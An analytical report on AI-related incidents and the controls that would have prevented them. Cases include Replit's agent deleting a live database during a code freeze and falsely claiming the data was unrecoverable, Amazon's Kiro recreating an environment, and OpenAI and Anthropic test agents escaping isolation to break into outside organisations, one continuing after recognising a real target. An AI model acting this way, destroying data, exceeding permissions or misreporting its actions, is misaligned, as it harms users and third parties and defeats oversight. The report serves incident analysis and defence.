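In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. Lemkin had told it to show all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). After the deletion, the agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025).

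Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode for the agent. He also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

The agent was instructed to get human approval, but nothing outside it enforced this, and it had enough access to delete live data. Separating the databases would have protected the data even if the agent ignored every instruction. The recovery worked, but a less persistent user might have believed the agent and given up, so staff need to know how to restore a system without asking the AI. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but an LLM's explanation of its own behavior is not reliable evidence of the cause.

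In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) used a smaller case to illustrate its advice on agents. An AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal.

ASD recommends having a person review and approve such actions. This review would have helped only if the request had mentioned the other customer, because most people would readily approve "Book the 6 pm class?" The booking system should also have prevented one customer's assistant from changing another customer's place.

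### Amazon's disputed outage

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Decoder, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs two people's approval, but Gizmodo reported that it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

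Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, not AI, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected one service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". In a later dispute over failures of its shopping site, Amazon said that only one recent incident had involved AI tools and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI.

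Both accounts of the December outage could be true. An agent may have chosen a destructive action, and excessive permissions may have allowed it. Narrower permissions or a required second approval would probably have prevented the outage in either case, so the dispute hardly matters to an operator choosing controls. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The dispute matters more for judging the agent. An engineer with the same permissions might never have deleted the environment, in which case replacing the engineer with an agent increased the risk.

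### False diagnoses in a patient's record

In 2025, a London man without diabetes received an invitation to a diabetic screening appointment. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) traced the invitation to a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain and probable heart disease, and gave a made-up hospital address.

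According to Patient Safety Learning, a National Health Service (NHS) representative called this a "one-off case of human error" and said the practice's AI was supervised. The blog post *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?* reports the explanation that a staff member noticed problems in the draft, became distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. A nurse questioned the entry at a routine blood test the day after the letter arrived.

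The reviewer did the difficult part by noticing the error, but still failed to keep it out of the record. That last step can fairly be called human error, but the tool generated the false diagnoses. Calculations of how many errors get past a reviewer usually count every noticed error as stopped. Software could have held back the draft until the reviewer confirmed the corrected version, and a simple check against a list of real hospitals would have flagged the address.

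The case did little harm and was easy to trace because the summary was labelled as Annie's. In August 2026 the patient watchdog Healthwatch England warned that AI tools that write consultation notes were making similar mistakes, getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that patients were often the ones who noticed.

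### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how long OpenAI took to realise this:

- 8 July: the main part of the attack began. It peaked between 11 and 13 July.
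- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the breach.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI (2026) has deactivated the research prototype involved, restricted access to it, and increased the company's monitoring. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

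Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

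OpenAI had isolated its models, but they got past the barrier. Anthropic and its testing partner believed they had isolated theirs, but a misunderstanding had left an internet connection open. The Claude models were also told in the prompt that they had no internet access, so they at first mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Both developers had turned off safeguards they use in public products, and Anthropic says its safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

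Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right about the open connection, but less so about Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that a target was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

Operators can apply the lesson about isolation without running hacking tests. A water company that believes its plant network has no outside connection should try to reach the internet from inside that network, and try again after every change.

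### When outsiders use the AI

Some incidents at infrastructure operators involve AI that the operator never adopted. Between December 2025 and February 2026, attackers used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. They seriously compromised its office IT and then tried to get into its operational technology. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that the attackers seemed to have no previous experience with operational technology. Dragos, the security company that analysed the attack, found no evidence that they reached those systems, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

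A policy on the utility's own use of AI would have made no difference. Dragos recommends network segmentation, strong authentication and monitoring, all of which operators needed before LLMs existed. Dragos sells industrial security, but governments routinely recommend the same measures.

Outsiders can disrupt a service without attacking its computers. In December 2025, after a small earthquake, a picture on social media appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster, England. Network Rail found the bridge intact, but stopping trains for about an hour and a half to inspect it delayed 32 services (1News, 2025). People suspect the picture was made with AI, but its origin remained unverified, according to *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS.

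The rail minister told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, according to Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). That was probably the right decision, since a delay is much less serious than a train crossing a broken bridge. A faster way to check, such as a camera on the bridge, would have shortened the delay whether the picture came from an AI model or ordinary editing software.

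### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The FAA halted departures nationwide for about four and a half hours, the longest such stop since September 2001. Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was all coincidence, it was the greatest in history, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026).

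The government and the companies reported no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages, and Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its own, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports. The explanations they gave were quite different:

- **Microsoft:** a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer
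- **FAA:** overloaded old equipment
- **JPMorgan Chase:** a software bug
- **Apple:** an internal update
- **NSA:** a problem during scheduled maintenance

The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to patches for a security flaw in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. AI had helped to find the flaw in October, and some systems did not restart properly after staff patched them. AI therefore contributed indirectly to the outage, but no AI system malfunctioned. One newspaper reported that Wall Street executives had privately described similar trouble with patches, but Reuters could not verify the report.

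An analysis cited in TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) found no worse run of outages since August 2013. But a security specialist quoted in the same article points out that timing alone does not establish a common cause. Some people blamed staff cuts instead, also without evidence.

Testing each patch and keeping a way to undo it might have kept the NSA's network running, but controls on AI systems would not have. Such testing is hard to reconcile with the pressure to patch quickly. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy argues in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that AI can now find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, so infrastructure operators must speed up every step of patching. He also recommends firewalls and segmentation to protect software that operators cannot update. For plant equipment, using these measures to gain time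 for testing seems wiser than skipping the test.

### How the controls compare

| Incident | Control that was absent | Control that was present but failed | Control that would have made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate live and development databases | An instruction to show changes first | Filters against prompt injection, because there was no attacker |
| Gym waiting list | Approval of the removal; a limit in the booking system | The gym's rule on how early people can book | Logging, because the other customer had already lost the place |
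| Amazon | Compulsory peer review | Access permissions | A list of the tool's software components |
| London patient | A block on saving uncorrected drafts | Human review | Tighter access limits, because the tool only had to write a summary |
| OpenAI's tests | The safeguards used in its public products | Isolation and monitoring | An AI policy at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's tests | Isolation; live monitoring | A statement in the prompt that there was no internet | AI policies at the organisations Claude entered |
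| Monterrey utility | Not established | Defences of the office network | Rules for the utility's own AI |
| NSA | Not established | The patching process | Human approval of AI outputs |

Some entries are judgements based on incomplete accounts, especially the Amazon entry, where the parties disagree. Still, written instructions failed at Replit and in Anthropic's tests, and limits outside the model would have helped in both cases. The London case is different because the tool could do harm without unusual access, as long as its output reached the record.

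### What the reports leave out

Disclosure is highly selective. The Replit case became public because Lemkin posted about it, and the Amazon case because insiders spoke to a newspaper. A utility that discovers a bad AI-written work order has little reason to tell anyone. Even a detailed report can omit important facts. Forlini points out, for example, that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave its agents.

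Failures of predictive software in hospitals can easily stay hidden. A Tennessee hospital's software was supposed to detect missing drugs but apparently overlooked a nurse's thefts of fentanyl for months. The failure appeared in a disciplinary order against the nurse. According to CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, US healthcare facilities do not have to report malfunctions of such software to anyone.

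**Near misses** are even less visible. If the reviewer in London had saved the right version, the tool would have made the same error, but there would have been no incident to report. ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, expanded its reporting network in August 2026 to cover AI errors and near misses. In its survey of 124 people, mostly safety, quality and risk leaders, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

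A count of failures cannot give a failure rate without the number of times people used the system. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a surgical navigation device that gained a machine-learning feature in 2021. US regulators received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injury in about three years before the change and at least 100 in about four years after it, or roughly nine times as many a year. But if surgeons also used the device nine times as often, the rate did not change. The reports are also not meant to establish causes, and the manufacturer denies that credible evidence links them to AI.

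Anthropic's review is unusual in reporting the total number of runs, which makes it possible to calculate a rate. The rate was six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. However, it comes from hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so it can't be used to estimate how often a maintenance assistant would misbehave.

Incident databases can add errors. The OECD's incident monitor, for example, uses AI-written summaries. Its entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (OECD, 2026) presents the disputed account of Kiro's role as fact. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (OECD, 2025) calls the data loss permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data. Anyone who counts such entries should first read the original reports.

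A utility can calculate its own error rate if it marks AI-drafted work orders and its planners log the dangerous drafts they catch.

### Incident reporting duties

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. Other laws require operators or the developers of the largest models to report incidents.

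| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Generally 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
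| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators and other organisations in listed sectors | Significant incidents that affect their services | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report about a month later |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators that CISA's implementing rule covers | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments |

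Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table are maximums, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, among others. Amazon's dispute suggests that providers and deployers will often disagree about the cause, and providers have an interest in blaming the user.

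The reporting duty also covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect on most infrastructure AI before the rules for those systems apply in December 2027. Disruption to infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, so a power cut that engineers repair overnight may not qualify unless it also causes one of the other harms. None of the incidents described here would clearly have required a report under Article 73, even if all of them had happened in the EU after that date.

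NIS2 may fill part of this gap because an incident can be reportable without an attacker. If an operator's own agent shut down a pumping station and seriously disrupted supply, the operator would probably have to report it. The US law concerns systems that someone jeopardises without lawful authority, so it probably would not cover the same accident.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' intrusions before the public learned of them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission later asked both companies for more information. It plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, though a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The EU AI Act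 has exemptions for research, so the Commission may have to argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal testing.
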